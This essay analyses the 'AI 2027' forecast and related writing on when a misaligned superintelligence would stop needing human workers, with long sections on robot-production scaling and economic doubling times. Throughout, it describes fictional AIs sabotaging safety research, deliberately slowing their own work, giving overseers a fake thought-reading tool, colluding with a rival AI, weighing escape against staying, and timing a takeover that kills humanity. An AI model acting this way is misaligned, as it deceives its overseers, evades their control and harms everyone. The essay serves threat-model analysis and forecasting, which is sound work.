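# AI 2027 on how long a misaligned superintelligence would need human labour

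## What the scenario says happens between superintelligence and takeover

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence in the form of a story with two endings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 onwards. In the "slowdown" ending, people survive, though a small committee ends up in control of the most powerful AI. In the "race" ending, an AI surpasses every human mind by December 2027 and kills nearly all of humanity in mid-2030. For much of the time in between, it employs people because it has few machines able to do physical work.

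Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before founding the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the story. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean estimated how much computing power each side would have. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts in a livelier style. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he had volunteered part-time since October 2024. The team worked through one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and repeatedly scrapped the draft and started over. According to the web edition of *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people also informed the text.

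The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful course from the same starting point. They recommend neither. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they tried to get the large matters right, such as misalignment and the role of government, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. The dates also warrant caution, because 2027 was the single year the authors thought most likely for such AI, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

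### Terms, and events up to December 2027

AI 2027 defines a superintelligence as an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The definition covers only thinking, so a superintelligence could design a better welding robot than any engineer and still have no equipment to weld with.

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers meant to give it. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a document of goals and rules, but its researchers have no reliable way to look inside a model and see whether the training worked. AI 2027 compares its misaligned AI to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as much as he has to.

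Self-sufficiency means AIs and their machines could keep running and growing without human labour. No AI is self-sufficient in 2027, because people still mine the metal, run the power stations and replace the parts that fail. An AI that lost all these workers at once would soon stop running.

In the story, OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up its own research, and China steals one of the models in February 2027. By September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials still votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December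 Agent-5 is a superintelligence.

### December 2027: people still run everything

At this point people do nearly all of the world's physical work and hold every formal office. AI has taken over about a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment remains within its historic range. Kokotajlo told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he expects the outside world to look much the same when superintelligence arrives, because the companies are aiming to automate AI research before other work such as law.

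Agent-5 itself mostly gives advice. Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress talk to it through a video avatar, most of them for hours every day. It explains complicated questions better than any of their staff could. It also slants its answers to serve its own interests and arranges favours between politicians. An open coup might already succeed, but Agent-5 prefers not to risk one because people could probably still switch it off. Even so, Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

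AI 2027 gives political reasons for such an early date. In January 2028 there is no robot army, and people still run the power stations. But within a few months Agent-5 knows everything important in the company and the government, and most senior officials trust it. Agent-5 also designed much of the system meant to monitor it, and has been working to sabotage that system. An official who wanted to shut Agent-5 down would have to persuade colleagues who take their advice from it.

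### 2028: people build the factories

By the middle of 2028 Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computers. It still asks permission for large decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and people begin losing their jobs to it. Copies of Agent-5 inside the government manage the transition so well, with generous help for people who lose their jobs, that people are happy to be replaced.

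Agent-5 meanwhile persuades the American military that China is using AI to build frightening new weapons, and promises a way to counter them within months. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by opening special economic zones, where they waive ordinary regulation and let an AI plan the factories and laboratories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Many workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high salaries and shares in the business.

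These workers build factories to designs that are generations ahead of anything they know. Agent-5 directs every detail of the construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that such a worker is a kind of "moist robot". He imagines millions of paid people, some with no knowledge of building, each with a superintelligence watching through the phone and telling them which part goes where.

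The zones make some goods for consumers and the military, but most of their output goes into more factories. Kokotajlo expects an AI company in this position to buy car plants, or partner with their owners, and convert them, since robots and cars need similar parts and materials. The output would include mining and construction machines, driverless vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoid robots. Lifland said on AXRP that the AI first directs people to build things, including robots, and that those robots then build more factories, which produce more robots.

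By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month, but they still depend on the outside economy. They take in shipments from ordinary businesses and strip existing equipment for what they can use. AI 2027 estimates that these inputs let the zones double in size in less than the year or so they would need on their own.

### 2029: people become unnecessary

Both countries are now heavily armed with new weapons, and their governments are looking for a way to end the standoff. The superintelligences propose that America and China each retire their AI and install a shared successor, Consensus-1, programmed to want both nations to flourish. Inspectors watch both sides replace their chips. The treaty is a sham, because DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and the two systems had already agreed in 2028 to support each other's interests against the humans. Consensus-1 inherits the goals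 of both. Because the merger leaves only one superintelligence, governments can no longer play one off against the other, as they might in principle have done before.

In AI 2027, robots and factories have overcrowded the existing zones by late 2029, and governments allow new zones all over the world. It is easy to win support for these because the early investors are now trillionaires. Humans were building the factories about eighteen months earlier, but people now realise that they are obsolete. A few niche trades still supply the robot economy, such as finding old, unused equipment and taking it to a collection site to sell for scrap. Other people, including leaders and managers, go through the motions of their former work. The rest live on a luxurious basic income.

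Life is good by most measures. Poverty has ended and most diseases have cures. Public trust grows with each week that passes without treachery. Meanwhile, Consensus-1 keeps gaining power, prioritizing certainty over speed.

### 2030: expansion and killing

Early in 2030 the robot economy fills the last of the zones and large parts of the ocean, leaving room only where people live. Consensus-1 gets permission to build there too, and for about three months it spreads factories and solar panels across the prairies and icecaps, working around the inhabitants. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors. Its machines then spread through the solar system.

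In the full text of AI 2027, the AI kills the remaining people because they had become an impediment to expansion. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the plot omits this motive. In the summary, the AI strikes once it has enough robots, which makes it sound as though people die as soon as their labour stops being useful. In the full text, several months separate the two events. Lifland is also less sure that the AI would kill everyone than the story might suggest. He told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks such an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive.

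### Why people go along with it

Until 2030 the AI hardly needs force. The workers in the zones have lost their old jobs and are paid very well for new ones. Investors have made many times their money back from superintelligence and want to put in more. Kokotajlo argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that this would drive the build-up even without a rival abroad. A rival gives governments an even stronger reason to build. American officials can argue that if China builds a vast robot industry and America does not, America will lose the next war, and Chinese officials can argue the same about America.

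Agent-5's advice is also very good, and officials who refuse to use it lose ground to competitors who do. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist, given that many important people already wanted to believe in it. Critics of the technology have repeatedly predicted disasters that didn't happen, and by 2028 people treat them as a joke.

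Deception still matters at certain points. Agent-5 gives its overseers a fake tool for reading its thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, but then wrongly classifies Agent-5's thoughts as harmless. The alarm about enemy weapons comes from two AIs that are secretly cooperating. Without those lies, the zones might still have opened, but the committee might have stopped Agent-5 first.

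The change in public mood is harder to believe. In October 2027 the leaked memo sets off a massive backlash and Congress is issuing subpoenas, but by the middle of 2028 people are content to lose their jobs to the same company. AI 2027 attributes this to sudden prosperity and skilful management. The plot may not depend on the change in mood, though. In the slowdown ending, most voters in March 2028 still want AI development to stop, and the factories are built anyway.

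### Three dates

AI 2027 has humans losing control at the end of 2027, which Lifland called the "point of no return". The AI kills people about two and a half years later, in mid-2030.

AI 2027 places self-sufficiency somewhere between superintelligence and takeover but does not date it. At the end of 2028 the zones still trade heavily with the human economy, and AI 2027 treats a "truly autonomous" zone economy as hypothetical. By late 2029 people have little of value left to sell, and some of it is scrap, so the zones hardly depend on them. Self-sufficiency therefore belongs in 2029, and late in the year is the safer reading. That gives roughly two years in which a superintelligence has escaped human control but still needs human labour, then about half a year in which it no longer does. Lifland said on AXRP that the authors do not feel strongly about the exact length of the gap.

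The order of these dates matters more to the plot than the dates themselves. A general strike in the zones in 2028 would have hurt Agent-5 badly, but nobody calls one because the workers are well paid and the governments that might have encouraged them are taking Agent-5's advice. Nobody has cause to strike until the end of 2029, when a strike would make no difference.

### The same factories in the slowdown ending

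The slowdown ending branches off when the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with models whose reasoning people can read. The robot build-up still happens, and it begins before superintelligence arrives. In February 2028, when OpenBrain's best model beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, America and China announce special economic zones. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, by then worth $10 trillion, can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. Counting every kind of robot, OpenBrain projects a million a month by the middle of 2028, about half a year sooner than in the race ending.

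The work is also much the same. By May 2028, AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and explain exactly how to install each piece of equipment, while other copies stay on the phone with suppliers. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement, but there are too few of them to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon gets priority for them. In June, factories around the world run day and night with shifts of newly recruited workers.

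By 2029 people in this branch can see that AIs and robots will soon do almost everything. Some take makeshift government jobs and others live on a basic income, much as they do under Consensus-1. They survive 2030 because the American superintelligence, built by the slower, more careful programme, has the goals its makers intended.

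## Would a superintelligence wait for robots before turning on people?

In the race ending, the AI kills people two and a half years after the point of no return. AI 2027 gives five reasons for this delay. An AI gains more power inside its company than outside it. An open coup at the end of 2027 might succeed, but people could still switch the AI off. If it killed people before machines could run the power stations, mines and chip factories, it would soon stop running too. It loses almost nothing by waiting. People will go on cooperating in the meantime.

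### Staying or escaping

In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays at OpenBrain and works to make its successor loyal to it. Many people instead expect a misaligned AI to start by copying itself onto outside computers and hiding there. In August 2026, Lifland told AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, why Agent-4 doesn't escape, and credited Kokotajlo with the idea. A few companies control most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI could not take many without someone noticing. With so little computing power, it would improve more slowly than the AIs still inside the companies. If it spread to more machines, people would be more likely to discover it, and would then unite against it.

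Filan summed this up as a choice between freedom and computing power. Lifland thought an AI that stayed with its company would gain more than computing power. Within months, it could be making almost all of the company's strategic decisions, and it would then gain influence over the most powerful people in the world.

Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest for an AI that cannot pass on its goals. If the company is about to replace it with a model that wants something else, it has little to lose by leaving. In the story, Agent-4 avoids this by deliberately slowing its work on new capabilities, which gives it time to shape Agent-5. Filan asked why an AI should find it easy to give its successor the goals it wants when people had failed to do so. Lifland answered that Agent-4 could put perhaps a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. He also said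 that copying existing goals might be easier than instilling new ones, though he was unsure of that. The argument for staying is therefore weakest for an AI like Agent-4, which is still some way from superintelligence. By 2028 Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers, so it has nothing to escape from.

### Why not a coup, or a massacre, in 2027?

An AI that already has the government's trust has little to gain from a coup, and a failed attempt would expose it as an enemy. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that a rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force. Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, thinks this could become possible once governments and armies depend fully on AI. Either view gives the AI a reason to wait, since Steckler's implies that a coup would probably fail and Cotra's that its chances would improve as dependence on AI grows.

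Killing everyone in 2027 would be worse for the AI than a failed coup, because it would not yet be self-sufficient. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026) that forecasts of extinction pay too little attention to supplies and transport. Kaveh says they treat the physical world like a computer that a clever program can hack, when hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. Kaveh offers this as an objection to AI 2027, but it supports the claim that an AI would need people at first. The disagreement is about how soon it could stop needing them.

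### What the AI risks by waiting

Waiting another year is worthwhile for the AI if the extra machinery lowers the risk of collapse by more than the delay raises the risk of losing control. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI striking today had a 20% chance of failing because its machines could not keep going without people, and that a year of building would cut this to 2%. It should wait unless it saw more than about an 18% chance of losing control during that year. AI 2027 treats the real risk of losing control as tiny, so even a small gain in reliability would justify a long delay.

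Lifland told AXRP that the biggest danger for the AI in waiting is that people might decide to take back control, and that the AI would know this to be extremely unlikely. Some people argue that it would hurry anyway, because a few more galaxies become unreachable every year. He replied that this is a very small fraction of what the AI could still have. His team also considered freak events such as a solar flare or an asteroid strike.

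Filan still found two years strange. AI had been improving very fast until then, so he reasoned that something much slower must determine when the AI strikes. He suggested it was the time needed to build all the physical things the AI wants. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic, but said he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing. He also admitted to "a bit of a weird combination": the AI is sure that people are under its control and won't change their minds, but not sure it could survive without them.

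Agent-5 spends months advising officials and sees how they respond, but it cannot fully test an economy without human workers while it still relies on them, and nobody has ever run one. The time needed to build that economy explains the delay only until late 2029, when people have almost nothing left to contribute. Agent-5 waits the last half-year out of caution and because it has no reason to hurry.

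People must also keep working for the AI throughout 2028 and most of 2029. Kaufman (2026) gives an ordinary economic reason to expect this in *Teleoperated Humans*. Kaufman thinks that in the near future, computers will change the physical world mostly by telling people what to do. Drivers already work this way with satellite navigation, steering through traffic while the software chooses the route. Many tasks are easy for people but hard for robots, and an AI that works through people avoids many legal and social limits on what it may do itself.

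The cooperation in AI 2027 is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to be deceived. It would be much harder to sustain if someone could prove that the AI was hostile, which another AI might be able to do.

### Striking early and keeping some people to work

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* describes an AI, U3, that feels it cannot wait. Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*. By early 2026, U3 secretly controls its company's data centres and has copies running in China, Israel and Russia. But rival AIs are becoming more capable and more numerous every day, and one of them is telling people that U3 is misaligned. Officials dismiss the warning as a competitor's complaint, but U3 still decides it cannot wait for governments and companies to hand it power, and chooses a more violent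 course than it would have liked.

U3 tricks America and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range missiles, then releases engineered diseases. It has already hidden bases around the world, stocked with AI hardware, excavators and manufacturing equipment. Criminal groups and cults, some of which it vaccinated in advance, come to work there. U3 also offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders, and Russia accepts. By January 2027 only 3% of humanity is alive, which would be about 240 million people. U3's soldiers round up survivors, and industry recovers under its direction, but robots don't outnumber human labourers until 2031.

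Clymer accepts that an AI would depend on human labour. U3 needs people for longer than the AIs of AI 2027 do, although it strikes almost four years sooner. But Clymer denies that a massacre before the robots are ready would be suicidal. An AI that needs workers does not need eight billion of them, so its dependence protects only some people.

The early strike deprives U3 of most of the world's specialists and suppliers, though, and brings a nuclear attack on its Russian allies. A reader objects in a comment below the story that 3% of humanity could not maintain the industry U3 needs. The survivors' condition may be a bigger problem than their number, since they are scattered and many are starving. Clymer gives U3 a stock of chips but does not explain who makes new ones. Lifland, who brought up the story on AXRP, thought such a strategy possible but harder than staying inside the company.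 Clymer warns that the details are "probably wildly off".

U3 takes this gamble only because it has rivals. An AI as secure as Agent-5 would have no reason to.

### Takeover within a year

Paul Christiano led safety work at OpenAI and later at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he said the risk that AIs take over or disempower humanity within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. He thinks it is well above 10% if developers press on without precautions that slow them significantly. He called the risk "pretty severe" even over the next six to twelve months. A week earlier, he had told an audience in Toronto that takeover was a high risk within three years, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

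Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario Christiano fears. A swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and then copies itself outside it, which gives the swarm the benefits of both staying and escaping. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the American government.

Christiano's path includes a coup, which Agent-5 avoids in AI 2027 because of the risk. But a coup is compatible with the argument about labour, because a government can fall while power station crews keep working, and whoever controls the payment systems can keep paying them. The crews could also be forced to work. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a post in which Buck Shlegeris, also a safety researcher, put the chance that misalignment ends normal life within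 a year at "maybe 20%". Shlegeris counted people being enslaved as well as killed, and enslaved people could still run power stations.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists a further date between the point of no return and extinction, when AIs are visibly in charge. If Christiano's fears came true, that date might come within a year, but the AIs would still need human workers until they had enough machines. An AI as well placed as Agent-5 would do better to wait than to seize power openly, though seizing power openly could be the better choice for a less secure AI that expects its company to catch it.

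### Several AIs at once

By 2028, only two AIs matter in AI 2027, and they have agreed to help each other. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that OpenAI was probably ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that the team assumed one company would stay in front. He now thinks a close race is more likely.

A close race between AIs makes waiting more dangerous for each of them. While one AI builds strength, another might win the government's favour or convince people that the first is misaligned. Steven Veld, who worked with the AI Futures Project through the research programme MATS, wrote a scenario in January 2026 about superhuman AIs competing for control. In it, one AI arranges for China to steal it, which gives it a host with plenty of chips while making it look like the victim of a crime.

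The authors now expect a close race between AI companies, which is the most serious challenge to the claim that a misaligned AI loses nothing by waiting. Filan pointed out that if three companies were tied, each AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland suspects that the government would come to trust one AI above the others, and that even a two-month lead would matter a great deal during such rapid progress. If all the AIs were misaligned, he thinks they could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. If some were aligned and could show that another was not, the misaligned one might have to escape at once.

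An AI's need to move quickly is still not a reason for it to kill people. The competing AIs would all rely on the same power stations and chip factories, so an attack on the workforce would hurt the attacker too. Such an attack could make sense for an AI that had prepared for the resulting collapse better than its rivals, as U3 had. Most AIs would do better to secure chips and allies, which would take human support.

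### Killing people or keeping them

An AI might wait until it no longer needed people and then spare them, which Lifland thinks is more likely than not. It could, for example, move everyone to Antarctica, which would slow its expansion only a bit. He told AXRP that it might do this because it cared about people very slightly, or because it hoped to gain from acausal trade, a speculative kind of bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does what it predicts the other would want in return. Here the other party would be aliens who care about humans. Clymer's story ends similarly, with U3 having "a grain of morality" left and housing the survivors under glass domes.

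Kokotajlo also distinguishes between humans losing control and humans dying. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, he said he expects misaligned AIs to be in charge in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, is more pessimistic. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the institute, calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and says such an AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Lifland's argument that sparing people may take very few resources cannot settle this disagreement, because an AI that gave their survival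 no weight at all would have no reason to use even those few. Nobody knows how to predict which goals an AI will end up with. AI 2027 assumes that its AIs come to want things like power and resources for their own sake, and Lifland recalled giving that particular outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Guive Assadi offers a selfish reason for AIs to spare people, which Filan outlined to Lifland. Assadi expects many AIs with different aims, which will need something like property rights in order to trade. If the first AIs join the human system of property, they will have reason to preserve it after human labour has lost its value, and people could then live on what they owned. An AI that helped to kill people and take their belongings would have to worry that a more capable AI would later do the same to it.

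Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so an AI will not always have to fear a better one. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take a very long time. Lifland also thought that, in a fast takeoff, a government or company might gain the power to settle the future permanently, and that its choice would then matter more than how many AIs came later. Assadi's argument fails in AI 2027, where Consensus-1 has no rivals and no reason to fear a successor. It is stronger in a close race, where AIs would have one another to fear. But even there it works only if the AIs regard the seizure of human property as a threat to their own, and they could instead agree on rules that protect only AIs.

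## How fast could robots replace human workers?

AI 2027 allows about two years, from December 2027 to late 2029, to build enough machines to make human labour unnecessary. Researchers call such a build-up an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories, and growth in physical production keeps accelerating. They usually measure its speed by the doubling time, how long an economy or a stock of machines takes to double.

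### The plan in the appendix

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain their figures in an appendix on the robot economy. They base them on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries switched car plants to making tanks and aircraft and redirected raw materials and transport to match. In the story, superintelligences convert factories in the same way, and each generation of robots helps to build better factories for the next. The special economic zones buy what they lack from the human economy until they are as large as it is. After that they must find their own raw materials and energy, so by then they have built huge numbers of mining machines and solar panels.

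AI 2027 assumes that a million superintelligences in charge of converting factories to make robots do it about five times faster than factories were converted to military production in the Second World War. It describes this as a reasonable but very uncertain guess.

AI 2027 compares several doubling times. The human economy doubles in about 20 years, though fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. AI 2027 also describes a hypothetical artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

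AI 2027 gives a much slower rate for the zones, with a doubling time of about a year without human trade and less with it. Growth becomes roughly 32 times faster (about 1.5 orders of magnitude) within a few years. That cuts a doubling time of 20 years to about 0.63 years, or seven to eight months.

### Reaching a million robots a month

In AI 2027, special economic zones are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, or 12 million a year. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. The world also made 33 million wheeled robots that year, mostly vacuum cleaners.

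Full-year figures for 2026 are not out yet, but humanoid output had been doubling every six months, which would put it at about 64,000 this year. Denain and Rivière distrust the trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Industrial robots are growing much more slowly. Deloitte predicted that the number installed worldwide would pass 5 million in 2025 and could reach 5.5 million by 2026. China's exports of industrial robots rose 18.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Global robot programme launches as developing economies seek China partnerships* (2026).

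Alexander defends the speed of the conversion in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. His main example is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was finishing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support, talented managers and existing factories, and Alexander expects a superintelligence to have all of these too. He reasons that if officials in the 1940s could do it in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. He admits he is sceptical, but defers to Kokotajlo and the other forecasters because they have "done their homework" and he has only vague heuristics.

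Wartime growth rates give his doubts some support. Denain and Rivière found that annual growth rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold for American fighter production and from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold for tanks. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, reached 4.65-fold. On current trends, they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. Going from there to 12 million in a year would be a 60-fold increase. Even at synthetic rubber's pace, that would take more than two and a half years.

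Denain and Rivière also estimated how many humanoids people could build a year without superintelligent help if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well. AI 2027 reaches a similar level in one year instead of three, or in about half a year if the count starts when the zones open. Its superintelligence would therefore have to work three to six times faster than people. AI 2027 assumes a factor of five, which is within that range.

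It is hard to know whether a fivefold speedup is realistic. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles, so the same job at five times the speed would take about two months. A superintelligence could plan the conversion in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make and deliver the new machine tools.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. The AI 2027 scenario would require about 24 times that output within a year, though a superintelligence might reduce this by designing robots that rely less on reducers. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase in output is plausible by 2030. Reducers don't need to be made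 in clean rooms, as chips do.

Labour is less of a problem at this stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. In AI 2027, far more people than that are looking for work.

Some estimates of robot production are much higher than the story's. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from the 90 million cars the world makes each year, which weigh 135 billion kilograms at 1.5 tonnes each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if converted car factories could produce half that weight in robots, they would make nearly a billion a year. Todd thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years, and guesses that a superintelligence could expand production two to ten times faster than anyone has managed before. Without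 converted car plants, he expects the expansion to take much longer, since going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes 17 years if output doubles annually.

Kokotajlo went further in a comment on the LessWrong version of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, guessing that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. He could more easily imagine this happening faster than slower. AI 2027 has about one-eightieth as many robots at the same point, so it is cautious by its lead author's standards.

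A reader of Todd's post objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants rely on surrounding suppliers, and a shortage of one part can shut them down. The reader also thought that robots with many precise joints are more like surgical robots or chipmaking equipment than cars, and that scaling up their production would take 20 years. Another reader pointed out that the batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production. Both objections apply more strongly to making a billion robots than to making 12 million, which by the same estimate would use about an eighth of current lithium production.

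### Weighing a car factory

Once the factories exist, the speed of replacement depends on how quickly they can multiply. The appendix's main evidence is a calculation about Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which makes 750,000 vehicles a year. At about two tons each, these weigh 1.5 million tons. AI 2027 has no figure for the factory's weight, so it uses the Empire State Building for comparison, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and a low factory is probably lighter for its floor area than a skyscraper. AI 2027 concludes that the factory weighs well under a million tons and makes more than its own weight in cars each year.

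The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out most of what is needed to make a car, including the weight of the suppliers' steelworks, battery plants and mines. Tesla's factory also can't make another factory, because machine tools take different equipment and much more precise work than the same weight of cars. The calculation shows that the last stage of manufacturing can be very fast relative to the size of the plant, but an economy has to reproduce every stage.

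*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a much better estimate. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with other tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and everything it made was reinvested.

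The estimated doubling time for the economy is about a year. The more technical version, *AI industrial takeoff*, gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year when factories run at emergency levels, before allowing for construction delays or scarcer minerals. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by that rate gives a doubling time of 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected and factories ran only as hard as they do now, the economy would still double in just over two years. Construction delays lengthen the main estimate but leave it well under two years, and replacing fossil fuels brings it closer to two. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

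These figures are so far below 20 years because robots could staff new factories. Today's economy has little use for extra factories because nobody is available to work in them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's calculation does not depend on new inventions, and the economists Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if research were not automated.

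Other researchers have arrived at similar numbers. The appendix to AI 2027 recommends and broadly endorses a short treatment by Forethought, a research organisation. *AI industrial takeoff* cites a 2025 estimate by Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar as consistent with doubling in about a year. A one-year doubling time therefore has good support if robots can do all the work.

Getting to that point is slower, because today's economy has many shops and offices but few robots and too little of the machinery for making them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Growth in AI 2027 could reasonably be faster, because Binder assumes AI that can do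 human work but is not superintelligent, and keeps production methods as they were in 2017. The zones in AI 2027 also start small and can buy from a much larger economy. Still, Binder's estimate suggests that getting the zones started in 2028 is a more difficult part of the story than the doubling that follows.

### Could the robots fill the ocean?

In AI 2027, the robot economy has filled every zone and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, about 15 months after the zones reach a million robots a month. A rough calculation, which is not in AI 2027, suggests that the scenario's own growth rates are too slow for this. If robot production grows at the same rate as the robot economy, it rises from 12 million a year to about 29 million a year by early 2030 with a one-year doubling time, or to about 47 million with a doubling time of 0.63 years.

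By then the zones would have built perhaps 25 to 40 million robots in all. A tenth of the ocean is about 36 million square kilometres, so there would be roughly one robot per square kilometre. Factories would not fill the space either. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot of floor. At that density, the assembly plants for 47 million robots a year would cover less than 50 square kilometres, an area smaller than Manhattan. Mines, power stations and suppliers would need far more room, but still much less than the area of an ocean.

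If the zones already covered 10,000 square kilometres at the end of 2028, about the size of Lebanon, they would have to double nearly 12 times, or once every five to six weeks, to cover a tenth of the ocean by early 2030. Starting with ten times the area would only lengthen the doubling time to about eight weeks. These growth rates are comparable to those of the plants and insects in the appendix. One commenter on Todd's post estimated a doubling time of five weeks for small robots that copy themselves, because smaller machines work faster, but those robots are a different technology from converted car plants.

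AI 2027 could fix this problem by having the AI invent much faster machines during 2029, or by giving it a few more years. Thin sheets of floating solar panels would also cover more sea for the same weight. The problem affects how crowded the world is when the AI kills people more than it affects when the AI stops needing them.

The number of robots at the end of 2029 matters more for that, and on the same assumptions it would be roughly 20 to 25 million. A robot that works around the clock works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so these robots could do the work of about 100 million people if they were as capable as people. That is a small part of the world's workforce, but an AI whose only goal is to keep itself running could do without most of what people make for one another.

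### Robots in AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project returned to the subject in July 2026 with *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a new scenario in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but does not predict that this will happen. The scenario includes a robot build-up directed by AIs that are not superintelligent, which gives some idea of what the AI Futures Project now thinks industry could do.

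The AI 2027 team's later scenario is no more cautious about robots. A review on LessWrong, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes it as limiting the growth of robot and computer production to "only" fourfold a year. That means doubling every six months, slightly faster than AI 2027 implies. Production would grow faster without the limit, since companies in the scenario pay around $200,000 for a permit to make one robot. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots.

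The economy as a whole grows more slowly. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, report growth of about 85% a year by 2032–33, or a doubling in a little over 13 months. They also describe a cap that limits growth to one doubling a year. The reviewer on LessWrong finds the scenario's growth figures high and guesses 30 to 60% a year, but expects robots to disrupt the labour market sooner than they do in Plan A.

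### The case for decades

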